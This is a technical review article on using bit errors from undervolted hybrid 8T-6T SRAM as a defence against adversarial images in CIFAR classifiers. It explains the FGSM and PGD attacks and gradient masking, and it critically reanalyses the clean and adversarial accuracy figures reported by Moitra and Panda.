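# Hardware bit-error noise as a defence against adversarial images

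## Adversarial images and errors in low-voltage hardware

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that an image classifier assigns it to the wrong category. Most defences change how the classifier learns or clean up the picture before classification. Since about 2020, several groups of hardware engineers have proposed using hardware bit-error noise instead. A chip that runs below its rated voltage uses less energy and makes occasional mistakes in the numbers it stores or computes. The engineers hope these mistakes will disrupt the attack more than they disrupt the classifier's ordinary work.

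### From pixels to a label

A digital image reaches the classifier as a list of numbers, one per pixel in a greyscale picture and three per pixel in a colour one, scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is full intensity. The classifier is a neural network, a chain of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The results are the layer's activations, and they form the input to the next layer. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the whole network as

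F = softmax ∘ Fₙ ∘ … ∘ F₂ ∘ F₁

where F₁ acts on the image first and softmax turns the final scores into one probability per category. The category with the highest probability is the label. A chip that runs the network has to write activations into memory and read them back for the next layer, and errors can enter at that point.

A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on an image x whose true label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss changes as each weight or pixel value increases slightly. During training, a developer uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image so that the loss rises.

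### Attacks that follow the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of this kind:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The method moves every pixel value by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and explained why such small changes are enough. If a unit in the network adds up n inputs with weights of average size m, changing each input by ε in the direction that matches its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. The limit on each pixel stays the same as pictures get larger, but the shift grows with n. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, consists of 3,072 numbers. With weights of size 0.02 and ε = 0.031, the sum moves by about 1.9. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, typically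 moving the sum by about 0.03.

That arithmetic helps to explain why a network can tolerate a fair amount of random error on ordinary pictures, and it gives a reason to doubt that random error will do much against an aimed attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits with random noise of ±ε in every pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise. Training on adversarial images reduced the error rate to 17.9%. The experiment tested noise in the training pixels rather than bit errors in a finished network, so it does not settle whether hardware errors would work as a defence.

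Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is a step size, usually smaller than ε, and Π is a projection that moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the limit. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit, and FGSM is its one-step case. More steps can make the attack more effective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. They warn that testing with FGSM alone is not fully reliable, which applies to much of the hardware work.

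Two other attacks look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, rather than the most damaging change within a size limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that applies while the classifier still labels the image correctly. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and moves the image to the nearest boundary between categories.

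### Attack strength and accuracy

The attack strength ε caps the change to any one pixel value. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255, about 0.031, allows a shift of eight levels, which is hard to see in a photograph. A shift of ε = 0.3, about 76/255, is obvious in a colour photograph. It makes more sense on MNIST, because its handwritten digits are almost pure black and white and stay legible. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, FGSM at that strength cut an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. Above 0.5 the test is meaningless, since the attacker could turn every picture a uniform grey.

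The usual test strengths are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Some hardware papers test strengths as high as 0.3 on colour photographs, so their percentages are hard to compare with results at the usual strengths.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly, and adversarial accuracy is the share of attacked images that it labels correctly. Several hardware papers subtract adversarial accuracy from clean accuracy and call the result adversarial loss. Bhattacharjee, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, take a smaller adversarial loss to mean a more robust network. However, adversarial loss can also shrink when clean accuracy falls and the classifier labels no more attacked images correctly. For example, if noise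 lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 80% and leaves adversarial accuracy at 30%, adversarial loss falls from 60 points to 50.

Any new defence has to be compared with adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to label the attacked images correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, which is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model. Its adversarial accuracy is 75.28% at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. ImageNet is harder. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used four robust ImageNet classifiers with adversarial accuracies between 42.2% and 62.3% at 4/255. Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation, because the developer has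 to generate new attacks throughout. A defence that needed no retraining and saved energy would be attractive even if it improved robustness less.

### Eight-bit numbers and low voltage

Accelerators, the chips built to run neural networks, commonly save memory and energy by rounding weights and activations to short whole numbers, often of 8 bits. These bits represent 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and a scale factor converts their total into the value the network uses. In binary, 150 is 10010110. Flipping the lowest-order bit changes it to 151, while flipping the highest-order bit changes it to 22. Errors confined to the four low-order bits cannot change the stored number by more than 15, so an engineer who can choose which bits are at risk can limit the size of the errors.

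Energy is the reason to tolerate any errors at all. The power that a digital circuit spends on switching is

P = aCV²f

where a is the share of the circuit that switches, C its capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. Because the voltage enters as a square, a modest cut goes a long way. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, lowered an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card from 1.031 to 0.806 volts at the same clock frequency and reported a 38.8% improvement in power, about what the formula predicts.

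Undervolting causes errors in both logic circuits and memory. Transistors switch more slowly at low voltage, and if a signal in a logic circuit arrives after the clock has ticked, the result contains a wrong bit. On-chip memory (SRAM) stores each bit in a cell of a few transistors, and manufacturing makes some cells weaker than others. A standard six-transistor cell takes longer to read or write at lower voltage, and the weakest cells fail first.

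The bit-error rate rises exponentially as the voltage drops below the lowest level at which the memory works without error. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) gives measurements from 32 memory arrays in which a bit-error rate of 1% corresponded to roughly 30% less memory energy. At that rate, about 8% of 8-bit values contain at least one wrong bit if bit errors are independent.

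It matters to an attacker whether the errors change between runs. Memory errors tend to stay in the same places on any one chip, because a cell that is too weak for a given voltage will fail at that voltage again, and generally at lower voltages too. Stutz and colleagues found different patterns on different chips. *BERRY* (2023), which deals with low-voltage hardware for autonomous systems, likewise describes bit flips that persist through repeated reads and writes but fall in random places from chip to chip. Timing faults in arithmetic are less persistent and may change from one run to the next. A chip with unchanging errors amounts to a slightly different network that always gives the same answer to the same image, whereas a chip whose errors change between runs can give the same image two different labels.

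Engineers usually try to suppress these errors or make them harmless. Standard error-correcting codes are not enough because they cannot repair two or more wrong bits in a memory word, and at a 1% error rate a 64-bit word has a 13.5% chance of containing that many. Stutz and colleagues instead trained networks to tolerate the errors. On CIFAR-10 with 8-bit numbers, this saved about 20% of the energy and reduced accuracy by less than 0.8 percentage points. *GAVINA* (2025) describes an accelerator that sets its voltage according to the significance of the bit it is computing. This improved efficiency by 20% with a negligible loss of accuracy on ResNet-18, a widely used network.

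### Leaving the errors in

The proposal reverses this aim. In *Exposing the Robustness and Vulnerability of Hybrid 8T-6T SRAM Memory Architectures*, Moitra and Panda (2020) used hybrid memory, which stores the high-order bits of each number in reliable eight-transistor cells and the low-order bits in error-prone six-transistor cells. They deliberately let errors into the activations of selected layers of a trained network, without retraining it. Against FGSM, they reported adversarial accuracy 2 to 8% higher than without the errors. Other engineers have since used errors from undervolted processors, simplified multiplier circuits and analogue chips.

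An adversarial image has crossed a boundary between two categories, often by a small distance, and the attacker found that boundary using the error-free network. The defence relies on bit errors in the hidden layers to move the boundary, which may put the image back on the correct side. The same shift puts some ordinary images on the wrong side, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect the defence to reduce clean accuracy as well as improve robustness.

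### What the attacker knows

How much protection this gives depends on the attacker. A noise-unaware attacker uses the gradient of the error-free network to design an image, then tries it on the noisy network. An adaptive attacker designs the attack knowing the whole defence, including the noise. If the noise is random, researchers usually assume that the adaptive attacker knows its distribution but not the particular errors of the next run, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) do in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A query-only attacker has no access to the weights or gradients and can only submit images and see the outputs.

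In this invented example, a defence stops the noise-unaware attacker but fails against the adaptive one. The margin is the classifier's score for the true category minus its highest score for any other, so a negative margin means a wrong label. A clean picture has a margin of 1.0 on the error-free network, and the best attack at some ε lowers it by 1.2, to −0.2, so the attack succeeds. Bit errors then alter the network slightly. The clean picture's margin is still 1.0, but the old perturbation is no longer in the best direction and lowers it by only 0.9, to +0.1, so the attack fails. An adaptive attacker uses the gradient of the noisy network to find the new best direction and again lowers the margin by 1.2, to −0.2. If the errors change from run to run, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation.

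Real networks show gaps of this kind without any hardware noise. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified 86.0% of images from a seven-step PGD attack computed on an ordinarily trained copy, but only 50.0% when the same attack was computed on the network itself. The network had real robustness, but a test using only images computed on the copy would have greatly exaggerated it.

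Gradient masking deprives the attacker of useful gradients without eliminating the adversarial images. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that succeeded against it every time. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were broken, random or numerically unusable. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

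By 2020 most researchers who proposed a defence were testing it with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still got past all thirteen defences they chose. Even an attack that accounts for the noise may therefore be too weak. Athalye and colleagues list some symptoms of masking that readers can check for in published results: one-step attacks that beat multi-step ones, query-only attacks that beat gradient attacks, and accuracy that stays above zero however large ε is.

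Masked gradients do not hinder an attacker who relies only on queries, because such an attack does not use gradients. Reznik and colleagues, for instance, used an evolutionary method that needs only the classifiers' outputs to search for images on which robust classifiers disagree. Redrawing the bit errors might still hinder such a search by obscuring the small differences between outputs that guide it, but this needs to be tested separately.

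Moitra and Panda computed their FGSM gradients without the bit errors. They call the attack white-box, which usually means that the attacker has full knowledge of the network, but this attack did not account for the noise. The gain of 2 to 8% therefore measures how poorly an attack computed on the error-free network transfers to the noisy one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also computed their hybrid-memory attacks without the noise, and they attribute the protection from intrinsic hardware noise to gradient obfuscation.

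## The hybrid-memory design: how bit errors are produced and placed

Engineers first mixed strong and weak memory cells to save energy without losing accuracy. Srinivasan, Wijesinghe and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Driven Hybrid 8T-6T SRAM for Energy-Efficient Synaptic Storage*, stored the weights of a digit classifier in such a memory and accepted a few errors so that it could run at a lower voltage. Moitra and Panda calculated the errors by the same method, but put them into the activations as a defence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the design in 2021 with the same simulated cell and chose the same layers for the errors.

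### Weak cells and strong cells

A six-transistor cell uses four of its transistors to form two inverters. Each inverter holds the other at the opposite value, so the pair keeps one bit for as long as it has power. The other two transistors connect the pair to two wires, called bit lines, when the chip reads or writes. Because reading and writing share this route, the designer must compromise between making the cell hold its value during a read and making it give way to a write. The safety margins are sufficient for both at the rated voltage, but they shrink at a lower voltage.

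Srinivasan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. In a read access failure, the cell is too slow to deliver its bit before the read cycle ends. In a write failure, the cell does not switch to the new value in time. In a read disturb failure, the read itself flips the stored bit. In their simulations, read access failures were the most common at low voltage, and read disturb failures were rare enough to ignore.

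An eight-transistor cell has a separate route for reading, so a read does not disturb the stored bit, and the designer can optimise reading and writing independently. Failures in these cells were negligible at the voltages that Srinivasan and colleagues studied. However, the cell takes up 37% more area. At the same voltage, it also needs about 20% more power for reads and writes and 47% more leakage power, which a cell draws even when idle.

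Hybrid memory therefore reserves the strong cells for the high-order bits. In *6T-8T Hybrid SRAM for Lower-Power Neural-Network Processing by Lowering Operating Voltage*, Wu, Yu and Namba (2024) simulated the benefit for a small digit classifier with 32-bit floating-point weights. With no bits protected, the classifier kept 99% of its original accuracy only up to a bit-error rate of 0.001%. With the top nine bits protected, it kept that accuracy up to an error rate of about 0.25% in the other bits, some 250 times higher.

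In Moitra and Panda's accelerator, each layer has one memory bank for its activations and another for its weights. Every activation is an 8-bit number, and the engineer chooses how many of its bits go into strong cells. A ratio of 3/5 means three strong cells and five weak ones, so the bits worth 128, 64 and 32 are safe and the five lower bits are at risk. Both kinds of cell in a bank run at the same voltage, so the engineer controls the noise by setting that voltage and the ratio.

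### From transistors to an average error

The bit-error rates come from a circuit simulation rather than a manufactured chip. Moitra and Panda designed a six-transistor cell using predictive models of 22-nanometre transistors and simulated it in SPICE, a standard circuit simulator. They gave the cell a static read noise margin of 195 millivolts, the most disturbance it can withstand during a read without its stored bit flipping. Its write margin, a measure of how easily a new value can be written, was 250 millivolts.

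They then followed the procedure of Srinivasan and colleagues, which varies each transistor's threshold voltage, the voltage at which it switches on. Each transistor gets a random deviation from a bell curve with standard deviation

σ = σ₀ √(L_min W_min / LW)

where L and W are the transistor's length and width, L_min and W_min are the smallest allowed, and σ₀ is the standard deviation for a transistor of that smallest size. Small transistors therefore vary the most. Srinivasan and colleagues drew many sets of random deviations for a block of 256 by 256 cells and estimated the failure rate at each voltage.

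To turn a bit-error rate into an amount of noise, Moitra and Panda compare the numbers written to a memory bank, ν, with the numbers read back, ν′:

μ = mean(|ν′ − ν|)

This mean perturbation rises as the voltage falls and as weak cells replace strong ones. The paper describes the noise as partly deterministic and calls it "surgical noise", but an engineer can predict only its average size, μ, and not which numbers will be wrong.

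The reported μ is 0.01 at 0.68 volts with a 3/5 ratio. With a 1/7 ratio, it is 0.02 at 0.72 volts and 0.04 at 0.69 volts. With a 2/6 ratio at 0.65 volts, it is listed as both 0.06 and 0.1. If μ depends only on voltage and ratio, at least one of those two values is wrong.

The voltages apply only to this simulated cell. In *MATIC*, Kim, Howe and colleagues (2017) built a 65-nanometre accelerator with memory rated at 0.9 volts. The memory's first bit errors appeared at 0.53 volts, and all reads failed at about 0.4 volts. To get the same noise on another chip, an engineer would have to measure that chip and choose the voltage accordingly.

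### How large the errors are

This illustrative example uses round numbers instead of the simulated error rates. Suppose that the k low-order bits of an 8-bit number are in weak cells and that each flips independently with probability p. Suppose also that each stored bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A flip of the bit worth 2ʲ then adds or subtracts 2ʲ with equal probability, which contributes p · 4ʲ to the variance of the error. Adding up the k bits gives

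variance = p(1 + 4 + … + 4ᵏ⁻¹) = p(4ᵏ − 1)/3

For k = 5 and p = 0.01, the variance is 3.41 and the standard deviation is about 1.85 steps out of 256. In 95% of cases, all five bits are correct and the number is unchanged. The error averages about 6 steps in the other 5%, so the mean absolute error, which μ measures, is only 0.31 steps.

The table gives the same calculation for the ratios that the design uses, still with p = 0.01.

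| Strong/weak cells | Largest possible error (steps) | Standard deviation (steps) | Mean absolute error (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/2 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 5/3 | 7 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| 4/4 | 15 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| 3/5 | 31 | 1.85 | 0.31 |
| 2/6 | 63 | 3.69 | 0.62 |

Each extra weak bit roughly doubles the standard deviation. Doubling it through voltage alone would require four times the bit-error rate.

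Real activations do not quite fit the assumption that 0 and 1 bits are equally likely. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a large share of the stored activations are zeros. If the chip stores zero as eight 0 bits, any flip makes the number larger. With k = 5 and p = 0.01, a stored zero rises by 0.31 steps on average. The next layer adds up many activations, and errors that always increase the values are less likely to cancel out than errors in both directions.

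The noise in the actual design was probably much heavier than in this example. Moitra and Panda do not give a unit for μ, but if the full 8-bit range counts as 1, a μ of 0.01 is about 2.6 steps. With five weak bits, this requires a bit-error rate of about 9%. More than a third of the stored numbers would then contain an error, and the standard deviation would be about 5.5 steps. Their μ of 0.04 at 0.69 volts implies nearly the same bit-error rate. This supports the assumed unit, because the two settings use almost the same voltage and should have similar error rates.

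### The search for layers

A network has many layers, and errors in most of them do more harm than good. Moitra and Panda choose where to put the errors by trial:

1. They take a trained 8-bit network, fix the voltage at 0.68 volts and select one layer.
2. They try one to seven weak cells per number in that layer's activation memory. For each setting they attack the network with FGSM at ε = 0.05, computing the gradient without the errors, and record the adversarial accuracy with the errors present.
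3. They keep the ratio that gives the highest adversarial accuracy and move on to the next layer.
4. They label a layer "strong" if its best ratio gains more than 10 points over the error-free network and "moderate" if it gains more than 5. Layers that gain nothing are "weak".
5. They test combinations of the strong and moderate layers, each at its own best ratio, and choose the combination with the highest adversarial accuracy.

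Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe nearly the same search, but they test up to eight weak cells and shortlist every layer that gains more than 5 points.

Both groups applied the search to two networks. VGG19 is a plain chain of 16 convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, with five pooling layers that shrink the result. ResNet18 adds shortcuts that carry activations past some of its layers. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 categories. The search chose the following layers, numbered from 0:

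| Network | Dataset | Noisy layers, with strong/weak cells |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | CIFAR-10 | 1 (3/5), 2, pooling (2/6), 4 (5/3) |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-100 | 1 (3/5), 2, pooling (2/6), 5, pooling (5/3) |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 1 (4/4), 2, shortcut (5/3), 4 (6/2) |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 0 (5/3), 2, shortcut (6/2), 3 (6/2) |

All the chosen layers are among the first six, out of 21 in VGG19 and 24 in ResNet18. The search also put fewer weak cells into ResNet18, with at most four per number compared with six in VGG19.

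The procedure tests only a small part of the possible designs. With up to seven weak cells in each of VGG19's 21 layers, there are 8²¹ combinations, or about nine billion billion. Testing the layers one at a time takes only 147 trials, but the best ratio for a layer on its own may not be the best when other layers are also noisy. Moitra and Panda acknowledge that their choices may not be optimal and suggest searching for better ones with genetic algorithms or particle swarm optimisation.

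The selection rule has two weaknesses that affect how far to trust the gains. It maximises adversarial accuracy without limiting the loss of clean accuracy. It also picks the best of many noisy trials, which favours settings that happened to do well on the images used. Neither account of the search mentions a separate set of images for the final test.

### Why early layers, and why activations

Moitra and Panda explain the preference for early layers by arguing that later layers detect increasingly specific features, which noise easily corrupts. This would explain why errors in later layers are harmful, but not how errors in early layers weaken an attack. They offer no experiment that separates the two effects.

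Srinivasan and colleagues had found that, in their digit classifier, errors in the weights leading out of the input and first hidden layers did more damage than errors in the middle of the network, so they gave the early weights more protection. The two findings do not contradict each other, because the networks and the stored quantities differ, but layers that tolerate errors in one design may not tolerate them in another.

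Moitra and Panda report that noise in activations improved robustness more than noise in weights, as do Bhattacharjee and colleagues. Neither group gives figures for the comparison or explains the difference. Measurements by Stutz and colleagues at least show that activation errors disturb a network more than weight errors. In one of their CIFAR-10 networks, a 1% bit-error rate in the weights raised the error on ordinary images from 5.0% to 7.0%, while a rate of only 0.5% in the activations raised it from 5.2% to 21.6%.

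One likely cause is that they injected new errors after every block of layers, so the damage could build up through the network. Their errors could also hit any of the eight bits. The hybrid design avoids much of that damage by limiting errors to the low-order bits in a few layers.

### Energy and area

The layers that the search rejects need error-free memory, and two versions of the design provide it. The energy-efficient version stores their activations in eight-transistor cells and runs every bank at 0.68 volts. Moitra and Panda calculate that this uses 35.45% less energy than storing the activations in six-transistor memory, but takes 30% more area. The area-efficient version uses six-transistor cells at the rated voltage. It avoids most of the extra area, but it needs a second supply line and saves energy only in the noisy layers.

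Figures from Srinivasan and colleagues allow a rough check on the energy saving. Lowering the voltage from their rated 0.95 volts to 0.68 cuts switching power to about 51% of its former level. An eight-transistor cell uses about 20% more power, which brings the total to about 61%, a saving of 39%. Most of the saving therefore comes from cells that make no errors. A memory built entirely from these cells would save a similar amount at the same voltage, so the errors are justified only if they add enough robustness. The 35% saving applies only to activation memory, not to the whole accelerator.

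### Fixed errors and redrawn errors

In the circuit simulation, failures come from differences in threshold voltage, which are permanent, so the same cells should fail each time. For read disturb failures, Kim and colleagues explain that a mismatch between a cell's transistors gives it a preferred value, 0 or 1. At low voltage, a read can flip the cell to that value, and later reads return the same wrong bit. A cell whose preferred value is 1 corrupts a stored 0 but leaves a stored 1 intact. The chip rewrites activation memory for every picture, so the errors there depend on the picture even though the weak cells stay the same.

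Kim and colleagues used this stability by mapping the failing cells on their chip and training networks to work around them. At 0.50 volts, a digit classifier without this training misclassified 70.7% of images, while one trained on the chip's own map misclassified 13.0%, compared with 9.4% at full voltage. This training could hardly have worked if the errors had moved between runs.

Stutz and colleagues treat the pattern of faulty cells as fixed for a given chip and voltage, and they describe most bit errors as persistent. However, their figures for three chips suggest that less than half are. On the first chip, 2.744% of bits were wrong at the lowest voltage listed, but only 1.223% had persistent errors. On the second, the rates were 4.707% and 0.627%, and on the third, 2.297% and 0.204%. Most likely, the weak cells stay in the same places but many of them fail on only some accesses. Stutz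 and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the probability that a cell is faulty by the probability that a faulty cell produces an error, and they set the second probability to 100% as a worst case.

Errors in the second chip line up along memory columns rather than occurring independently, so they can hit the same bit position in many numbers. Flips from 0 to 1 were about three times as common as flips from 1 to 0, which would push stored zeros upwards more strongly than in the example above.

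A network can learn to depend on a fixed pattern of bit errors. Stutz and colleagues trained one network on a single pattern with a 2.5% bit-error rate. It misclassified 7.4% of images with that pattern and 61.6% with other random patterns at the same rate. To test networks' tolerance to errors, they kept each pattern fixed for the whole test set and averaged the results over 50 patterns, which is a reasonable way to simulate a population of chips.

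Moitra and Panda do not state whether their simulator kept one pattern of errors or drew new errors for each run, but it probably drew new ones. They derive only a bit-error rate from the circuit, which discards the positions of the weak cells, and they call the resulting noise probabilistic. The simulator of Srinivasan and colleagues, whose procedure they followed for the circuit, also introduces bit flips as the network accesses its weights. However, Moitra and Panda also show that an attacker can cut clean accuracy by more than 60% by selecting a section of memory whose errors push the stored weights in a harmful direction. This attack would be dependable only if the errors stayed the same.

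If the simulator did redraw the errors, its classifier was less predictable than one running on low-voltage memory would normally be. On a real chip, many of the errors would recur each time it processed the same image. The best layers and ratios might differ from chip to chip, and an attacker with access to one chip could learn that chip's errors.

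## The hybrid-memory tests: attack strength, layers and clean accuracy

After the search had chosen which layers would be noisy, Moitra and Panda attacked each network with FGSM at strengths from ε = 0.05 to ε = 0.3. They simulated the accelerator in software, using networks trained with 8-bit numbers. As in the search, they computed the attacks without the bit errors, and they did not retrain the networks. These tests are the basis for their headline claim, a gain of 2 to 8% in adversarial accuracy.

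### The cost on ordinary images

The errors lowered clean accuracy in all four tests. For CIFAR-100, the error-free figures below are the noisy accuracy plus the reported loss.

| Network | Dataset | Clean accuracy without errors (%) | Clean accuracy with errors (%) | Points lost | Increase in misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | CIFAR-10 | 91.39 | 88.78 | 2.61 | 30% |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.3 | 2.9 | 10% |
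| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 95.34 | 89.2 | 6.14 | 132% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 76.5 | 69.4 | 7.1 | 30% |

Moitra and Panda call the decrease in clean accuracy slight, which is fair for VGG19. But ResNet18 misclassified more than twice as many clean CIFAR-10 images with the bit errors as without them. Its lead over VGG19 on that dataset fell from almost 4 percentage points to less than half a point.

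ResNet18 lost more even though the search had given it fewer weak cells. This may be partly because its shortcuts carry corrupted activations past layers that might otherwise have smoothed them out. Moitra and Panda did not test this, but when they used bit errors to attack the stored weights, they found that VGG19 had more layers that could withstand the damage.

### Reading the adversarial loss

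For the final designs, Moitra and Panda plot adversarial loss against ε rather than adversarial accuracy. They report that the errors reduced adversarial loss for both networks on both datasets, but do not describe how the reduction changed with ε.

Because adversarial loss also shrinks when clean accuracy falls, the curves have to be corrected for the accuracy lost on ordinary images. Subtracting the noisy network's loss from the error-free network's loss and rearranging gives

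change in adversarial accuracy = reduction in adversarial loss − clean accuracy lost

On CIFAR-10, VGG19 therefore classifies more attacked images correctly only if its adversarial loss fell by more than 2.61 points. For ResNet18, the loss must have fallen by more than 6.14 points. If the errors did not change the accuracy on attacked images, the noisy curve would still lie below the error-free one by exactly these amounts at every ε, and the plot would appear to show an improvement.

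Moitra and Panda describe the "2 to 8%" as a gain in adversarial accuracy, but the curves that support it show adversarial loss. The next table therefore gives results for both readings, treating the percentages as percentage points.

| Network and dataset | Reduction in adversarial loss needed for a gain of 2 to 8 points | Change in adversarial accuracy if adversarial loss fell by 2 to 8 points |
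|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 4.61 to 10.61 | −0.61 to +5.39 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 4.9 to 10.9 | −0.9 to +5.1 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 8.14 to 14.14 | −4.14 to +1.86 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 9.1 to 15.1 | −5.1 to +0.9 |

If the claim is right, the curves for ResNet18 must be at least 8 points apart. But if the range describes adversarial loss instead, ResNet18 gained almost nothing and may have become worse at classifying attacked images.

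Moitra and Panda report that adversarial loss improved less for ResNet18 than for VGG19. ResNet18 also lost more clean accuracy than VGG19, by 3.53 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 points on CIFAR-100. At any attack strength where their description of the curves holds, VGG19's gain in adversarial accuracy must therefore exceed ResNet18's by more than those amounts. For both networks to gain between 2 and 8 points on CIFAR-10, VGG19 would have to gain more than 5.5 and ResNet18 less than 4.5. That is possible, but ResNet18 would then gain less accuracy on attacked images than the 6.14 points it lost on ordinary ones.

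They also observe that ResNet18 has a higher adversarial loss than VGG19. This does not necessarily mean that ResNet18 is less robust, because the error-free ResNet18 starts with a clean accuracy 3.95 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 6.3 points higher on CIFAR-100. If both networks classified the same number of attacked images correctly, ResNet18's adversarial loss would still be higher by those amounts.

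Bunzel argues against combining clean and robust accuracy into a single number, because any combination hides information about a two-dimensional trade-off. Here, a table of adversarial accuracies at each ε would have settled the question.

### A model of how the errors might help

A simple model with invented numbers shows how random errors could rescue some attacked images. As before, a negative margin means a wrong label. In the model, bit errors add a random amount to the margin, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

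A clean image with a margin of 3 then gets a wrong label only 0.1% of the time. If an attack has pushed an image's margin to −0.5, the errors bring it back to the correct side 31% of the time, but if the attack has pushed it to −2, they do so only 2% of the time. On these figures the errors seem worthwhile, since they correct many narrowly misclassified images and mislabel very few clean ones.

But the errors also push some attacked images from the correct side to the wrong one. An image left at +0.5 gets a wrong label 31% of the time. The errors therefore raise adversarial accuracy only when more attacked images lie just below zero than just above it.

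Suppose the clean margins across a whole test set follow a bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and an attack lowers every margin by the same amount. The changes in the table come from unrounded figures.

| Attack lowers margins by | Accuracy without errors (%) | Accuracy with errors (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Reduction in adversarial loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 93.3 | 91.0 | −2.3 | – |
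| 2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | −1.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 15.9 | 18.6 | +2.7 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 3.7 | +1.4 | 3.7 |

In this model, random errors always move accuracy towards 50%. They lower accuracy under weak attacks, raise it somewhat under stronger ones, and change it little once the attack has pushed nearly every image far past the boundary. Adversarial loss falls in every attacked row, including the one where the errors lowered accuracy on attacked images.

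The model loses 2.3 points of clean accuracy, close to the 2.61 points that VGG19 lost on CIFAR-10, and the largest gain in the table is 2.7 points. This agreement is weak evidence for the model, because a different spread of margins would give different numbers. The model also assumes, optimistically, that the errors raise the margin as often as they lower it. Errors that corrupt useful features would probably lower the margins of correctly classified images on average.

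Noise might also help by changing the network enough that the attacker's perturbation no longer points in the most damaging direction. The model leaves out this effect, and Moitra and Panda's experiments do not separate it from the one the model includes. Adding the errors to images with random perturbations of the same size, or recomputing the attack on the noisy network, could have separated the two.

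If the chip redraws its errors on every run, an attacker can also undo a chance rescue by resubmitting the image. The image at −0.5 still gets a wrong label 69% of the time, so three submissions have a 97% chance of producing at least one wrong label. With fixed errors, the image would get the same label each time, so resubmitting it would not help.

### Strong attacks with a single step

Moitra and Panda tested only attack strengths above the usual 8/255. At their weakest setting, ε = 0.05, FGSM changes each pixel value by almost 13 levels out of 255. They stopped at 0.3 because larger changes would no longer look minor, although changes of that size are already obvious in a colour photograph.

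The tests therefore leave out the attacks a person would be least likely to notice. The defence could work better or worse against those. In the margin model, the effect of the bit errors depends on how many images the attack has pushed across the boundary and how far, so the same errors can help at one attack strength and do harm at another.

A large ε does not make up for taking only one step. The gradient may change direction after a small part of the distance, and a multi-step attack would adjust to the change. In the model, extra steps push more images from −0.5 towards −2, where random errors rarely restore the correct classification.

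Accuracy under FGSM, a one-step attack, is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports an extreme example, in which a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM images at 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 84.89% but an accuracy of 0.00% under AutoAttack. Multi-step tests can also overestimate robustness. A network trained with a different method in the same paper had an accuracy of 51.31% under fifty steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. These networks had no hardware errors, so the figures do not predict how the hybrid-memory design would perform under AutoAttack.

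Moitra and Panda write that robustness to white-box attacks ensures robustness to black-box attacks of similar strength. The reasoning is that an attacker who knows less should do no better. This holds only if the white-box attack uses all the available knowledge, but theirs ignored the noise and took only one step.

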